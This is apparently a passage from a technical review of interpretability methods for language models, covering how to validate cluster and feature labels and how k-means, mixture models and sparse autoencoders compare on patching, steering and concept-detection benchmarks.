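Good scores on a few easy examples can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons, all chosen from the highest scorers on an earlier test. That test measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its label, using five of the strongest examples and five random ones. On new inputs, the labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. The correlation between the old and new scores was −0.1, but a strong correlation was unlikely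 because all 300 labels had high old scores.

A description can also score low because the test is flawed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model judged new descriptions of features by comparing them with existing automatic labels. People who examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor existing labels and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Checking predictions against actual cluster membership avoids the problem of poor labels, though the judge can still make mistakes.

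Researchers can revise a label after it fails. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) automates this with a loop in which an AI agent proposes, tests and refines a hypothesis. The final score should come from examples not used in the loop, because repeated revision can overfit a label to its test set.

### Telling real clusters from decoys

A language model can also judge clusters without labels. The researcher who built the k-means tree for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came entirely from one cluster, and the other contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to identify the set from a single cluster, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over 500 trials per setting, the judge was right about 97% of the time for k-means clusters and about 79% for features of an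 SAE with 65,536 features.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 18 points, since the standard errors are below two points. But the snippets the judge saw were more typical of their groups for clusters than for SAE features. For each of the 64 first-level clusters, the judge saw the 20 snippets nearest the centroid out of about 161,000 candidates, or about the top 0.01%. An SAE feature had about 39 candidates on average, so its 20 strongest snippets were about half of them. The researcher acknowledges that the weaker SAE examples may have confused the judge. Dividing the data into 2,048 clusters does not remove the imbalance, because 20 snippets are still only 0.4% of the roughly 5,000 candidates in each cluster.

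Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how much typicality matters. They took a similar test themselves on 56 SAE features from a small language model. Each question had four passages that activated a feature and one intruder that did not, so guessing would score 20%. The four passages came from the same tenth of the feature's activation strengths. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, which supports using a language model as the judge.

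If typicality has a similar effect in the Qwen test, it could account for much of the 18-point gap, though the two tasks differ. The 97% result shows that snippets near a centroid are recognisably alike, but is not good evidence that k-means clusters are more coherent than SAE features. A fairer test would draw snippets at random from all the members of each cluster and all the activations of each feature. Taking the decoys from one neighbouring cluster or one similar feature would also make it harder to succeed just by spotting a shared token.

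### Unrepresentative members

A label may fit only a small part of a cluster if it is based on only the most typical members or on inputs from a single dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. In a set of questions from Quora, these sentences seemed to concern the meanings of song titles. Those from Wikipedia suggested an unrelated meaning, and those from a collection of books suggested a third. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators in this work found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

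The label should be tested separately on central, random and edge members, and on at least one dataset not used in the clustering. If recall is 95% near the centre and 40% for random members, the label describes only the cluster's core.

### Words mistaken for meanings

A label may describe a shared meaning when the cluster's members share only a word or a spelling. Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster of words ending in "-est" that were also superlatives. To find out which property determines membership, a researcher could test "honest", which has the ending but is not a superlative, and "worst", which is a superlative without the ending. For a cluster of one repeated token, the researcher could test the same token in other contexts and different words in the same context.

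Translation is a stricter check on a label. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested automatic labels for SAE features of Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing a word. Features whose labels described content failed to activate on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on reworded English sentences. The factor of four is an upper bound because Karne had selected features that activated on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, which favours English and Russian. The selection treated the two Serbian alphabets equally, yet features failed to activate on the Cyrillic versions up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin ones.

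Sharma and colleagues edited code without changing its behavior and measured how much the clusters changed. The average Jaccard similarity between the old and new clusters was about 0.67 when they renamed variables and as low as 0.53 when they reordered statements. Clustering unchanged code twice would show how much of this difference comes from k-means itself.

### Weaker properties that the label omits

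As in the colour example, two clusters may both receive the label "red" even though their members differ in grammatical role. A label may be too broad if it fits the members of a neighbouring cluster as well as it fits the cluster's own.

The researcher can check a label by comparing clusters that share the obvious property. For the two "red" clusters, this means asking a labeller how examples from each differ, then writing new sentences that contain "red" in each grammatical role. If their vectors fall in the expected clusters, the role belongs in the label. Allowing several labels per cluster also helps, as Dalvi and colleagues did for a group of words that were both hyphenated and adjectives.

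### Themes found in random groups

A labeller may name a theme even for a random group of inputs, and a language model acting as judge may then approve it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses an automated system to label training text with over 33,000 concepts. Because of this risk, it includes a human study to check that the concepts mean something to people and are not just fluent phrases.

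Labelling random groups is a control that takes less work. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which has a language model label clusters of text excerpts, repeats its scoring with clusters of unrelated sentences and with descriptions reassigned at random among features. A researcher can do the same by mixing random groups of matching size with the real clusters, without telling the labeller which are which, and allowing "no common theme" as an answer. If the labeller names 90% of the real clusters and 60% of the random ones, being able to name a cluster is weak evidence that its members share a theme. The labels for the random groups should also go through the prediction test. If they do better than chance on new members, the test is leaking information about the groups.

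## Interventions and benchmarks against sparse autoencoders

A label can predict exactly which inputs fall in a cluster even if the network never uses the property the label names. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, one for language and one for topic, and French and English texts form clusters at −5 and 5 on the language entry. If later layers use only the topic entry, changing a vector's language entry from −5 to 5 moves it to the other cluster but leaves the output unchanged, so the clusters don't explain the model's answers even though their labels are correct.

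Something similar can happen in real models. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they used a separate model to compute a vector for its meaning, and they estimated how much each internal feature active on the question contributed to the answer. K-means clusters that were well separated by meaning could be poorly separated by internal contributions, and the reverse also happened. These clusters contain sampled answers instead of activations, and the contributions are only linear estimates. Still, a shared meaning is not enough to conclude that the model produced the answers in the same way.

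### Replacing, shifting and removing

To test whether later layers use a cluster, researchers usually change an activation h in one of three ways:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Patching: replace h with a target vector t | h′ = t |
| Steering: push h along a direction d | h′ = h + αd |
| Removal: take out the part of h along d | h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d |

Here α is the strength of the push, μ is the mean activation, and d has length one. Yu and colleagues used removal when they compared k-means with their learned codebook.

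A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a change in the output is weak evidence by itself. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore repeats its interventions with random directions, scaled to change the activation by the same amount.

Random directions may be too easy a control for clusters to beat, because real activations vary little along most directions and later layers may hardly respond to changes along them. Steering towards a different cluster or a random group is a harder comparison. In Levinson's study, random groups of SAE features steered Gemma about as well as most of the real groups. Levinson averaged the steering scores over three strengths, the largest 20 times the smallest, so the real groups could have done better at one strength without the average showing it.

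### Patching a centroid into Qwen

The researcher who built the k-means tree for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested two of its clusters by patching. The patch replaced the layer 20 activation of a prompt's last token with

h′ = μ + ‖h − μ‖ · c / ‖c‖

where c is the cluster's centroid, measured from the mean μ. The new vector points from the mean towards the centroid but stays as far from the mean as the original was, so an unusual distance can't be what changes the output. The patch alters only this one token's activation, but the tokens that the model generates afterwards can attend to it.

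One cluster contained the token "org" in Java import paths. The unaltered model continued a prompt ending in "import java" with ".io.InputStream" and more imports from the "java" packages. When the researcher patched in the cluster's centroid, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier" and then imported "org.junit.Test", as if the prompt had ended in "import org". The other cluster contained full stops at the ends of sentences. When the researcher patched its centroid into a prompt that broke off after "was", the model produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

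Both results are what the cluster labels predict. But the researcher shows only these two examples, gives no success rate and does not say how the examples were chosen. Even in random trials, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

Each of the two clusters also consists mainly of one token. Replacing the activation of "java" with an average activation of "org" may work much like editing the prompt, and a researcher could compute that average without clustering. The tree's separate clusters for "in" after a verb and "in" in medical text would make a better test. If patching in the medical centroid made neutral sentences continue with medical text, and patching in the other centroid did not, the model would be using a distinction the token alone doesn't provide.

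### Steering towards mixture regions

Shafran and colleagues steered with the region centres of their mixture of factor analyzers. Their rule moves an activation part of the way towards a centre μ_k:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ_k

With α = 0.4, a vector 10 units from the centre moves to 6 units away, and one 2 units away moves to 1.2. Adding a fixed vector of length 4 would push the second one past the centre. The rule also keeps 60% of the original activation, whereas patching discards all of it.

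The experiment used 250 randomly sampled centres from each mixture and 250 features from each SAE, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model continued the prompt "I think that" eight times at each of several intervention strengths. GPT-4o-mini gave the continuations two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well they matched the description of the centre or feature and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so fluent text unrelated to the concept scores close to zero.

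Region centres steered better than SAE features in most settings. The median score was about twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with layer 8 of Llama as an exception. The advantage came from matching the concept better, since fluency was slightly lower. At layer 18 of Gemma, average fluency was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the mixtures and 1.00 for the SAE. Using more regions gave no consistent improvement. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples.

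The paper shows the main scores only in a chart, but it gives exact averages for a preliminary test at layer 18 of Gemma, with 100 other centres and features:

| Steered towards | Moving part of the way | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Region centres (32,000 regions) | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE features | 0.177 | 0.195 |

When each method uses its better rule, the centres lead by 0.045. If the paper's error ranges of about 0.2 are standard deviations, that lead is about one and a half standard errors. It is also much smaller than the doubling in the main test, which compared medians. A few SAE features that steer very well could raise the SAE average without affecting its median.

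This would fit the results of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who argue that earlier comparisons underrated SAEs. They labelled SAE features of Gemma-2-9B using the tags people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that scored low on a measure of likely steering ability, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. The selected features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but as a group they steered less well than prompting.

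Shafran and colleagues used randomly chosen SAE features with automatic labels, so their result applies to typical features, and some of the low scores may come from bad labels. Comparing the best region centres with the best SAE features would require selecting both in the same way.

### Locating a variable

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether their regions could isolate one piece of information in an activation. In one benchmark, RAVEL, a researcher tries to change a single attribute of a named entity without changing the others. For example, the researcher takes the part of Tokyo's activation that seems to represent the continent and puts it into Paris's activation. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there. The other benchmark, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

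The table gives accuracy in per cent. Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM) uses labelled examples to learn which coordinates to exchange. DAS, also supervised, is the strongest method on most of these tasks.

| Model | Variable | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
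| | Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five. But labels helped here too, because DBM's masking procedure selected which parts of the mixture or the SAE to exchange. The mixtures also had an advantage over the SAEs because Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures, with between 25 and 250 regions, to the benchmarks' training examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text.

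The regions may not matter for RAVEL, since a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for all the data, matched the mixture's scores there. But on answer position it reached only about 35% in both models. Region centres without directions reached 39% on Gemma, so neither part comes close to the 80.2% reached by combining them. Since k-means provides only centres, it would probably do badly on answer position.

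### Reconstruction error

Shafran and colleagues included ordinary k-means when they measured how accurately each method rebuilds activations. The table shows the mean squared error, with 32,000 regions or clusters:

| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
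| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The paper states that SAEs have the lowest error in every setting, but in its own results another method has lower error at two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means has less than a quarter of the SAE's error. An SAE can combine many features, while k-means uses a single centroid, so this gap may mean that the SAE was applied incorrectly. At the other three layers, k-means does worse than the SAE, as expected. Layer 8 was also the exception in the steering test, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee good steering.

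### Exemplar Partitioning on AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes a test of how well a method detects named concepts in text. Its 500 concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half the texts in each set contain the concept.

A detector gives each text a score, which should be higher when the concept is present. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores give 1. The 36 positive and 36 negative test texts form 1,296 positive-negative pairs, so an AUROC of 0.937 means that the positive text scores higher in about 1,214 of them.

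Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. She scored each text against a region by the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's token activations and the region's mean. For each concept, she kept the region with the highest AUROC on the training texts and evaluated it on the test texts. The original AxBench study selected SAE features by the same rule.

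| Detector | Use of the concept labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | to train a direction | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | to train a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | to choose one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | to train a classifier on word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE, best feature | to choose one of 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| SAE, feature whose description supplied the concept | none | 0.755 |

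Exemplar Partitioning correctly orders about 34 more pairs per concept than the best SAE feature does, but only about eight more than word counts do. Many of these concepts are therefore easy to recognise from vocabulary, and the test provides little evidence about concepts that depend on context.

The score of 0.937 is also the best of ten versions, which combined five distance thresholds with two choices of detector, the region's mean or its exemplar. Five of the ten beat the SAE's 0.911, and only the best one beat the bag of words. With the same 5,796 regions, using exemplars instead of means lowered the score to 0.832, probably because exemplars lack the benefit of averaging.

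Labels contribute more to these results than the choice of dictionary does. Using labels to choose the best SAE feature, instead of taking the one that supplied the concept, raises the score by 0.156, six times the gap between SAE features and regions. A researcher exploring a model without labels would not get this improvement. The benchmark could also favour SAEs, because every concept began as the description of an SAE feature, and it can't measure whether clusters capture anything that no SAE feature describes.

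In addition, the detector uses the region's mean as a direction, much as a linear probe does, and never checks whether a token belongs to the region. A good score therefore shows that these means are useful directions, but not that the boundaries between regions are meaningful.

The best version of Exemplar Partitioning used 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than the SAE's four billion. The saving in computation isn't necessarily as large, because the method also compares each activation with thousands of exemplars.

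Rumbelow tested whether regions and SAE features detect the same things by comparing the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each. She used a dictionary of 20,295 regions at layer 12 and an SAE with about 16,000 features. Only 11% of regions shared more than half of their top tokens with a single SAE feature, and only 7% of SAE features shared more than half of theirs with a single region. Rumbelow notes that low overlap doesn't prove that either method misses a concept. Two good detectors of French could rank thousands of French tokens differently and have few of their top 100 in common.

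A good detector may still have little influence on the model's output. Intervening on regions of activation space can change a model's safety behaviour, but clean separation between regions did not predict the size of the effect.

### Probing and editing with single regions

The finest dictionary in Rumbelow's probing test kept up to 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on full activations. The gap depends on how much of each representation a classifier may use. With the coarsest dictionary, of 203 regions, the accuracies were:

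| Classifier uses | Regions | Activation entries |
|---|---|---|
| one coordinate | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| two | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| five | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| all | 78.6% | 95.9% |

One region is about as informative as the best single entry of the activation vector, but neither is very informative. The classifier improves much faster with more activation entries than with more regions, probably because each token has only one region label.

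The paper's appendix also reports results for these 203 regions on other parts of SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. When Rumbelow rebuilt each activation from its region's mean direction, the scores for preserving the model's outputs were 0.54 and 0.52, where 1 means no change. On SAEBench's version of RAVEL, the score for changing the intended attribute was only 0.06, and the score for leaving others unchanged was 0.49. The appendix gives no SAE results for these tests, so they don't show which method is better. But the low score for changing attributes suggests that a single coarse region works poorly for editing one property of an activation.

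### HDBSCAN clusters

All these interventions and benchmarks use k-means centroids or related methods. No one seems to have published a comparable patching or steering test of HDBSCAN clusters in a language model. The closest evidence comes from Berisha and colleagues, who divided a layer of image networks into experts and found that the networks kept more of their accuracy with HDBSCAN than with k-means. This shows that the clusters contain information useful for the task, but it doesn't test whether any single cluster affects the output as its label predicts.

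A test of HDBSCAN clusters would need a target vector other than the mean, which may lie far from every member if the cluster is curved. Patching in real members from dense parts of the cluster avoids this problem. A researcher could also patch in noise points whose inputs fit the cluster's label. If these had the same effect as members, the network would probably be using the property in the label, regardless of whether HDBSCAN had classed a point as a member or as noise.
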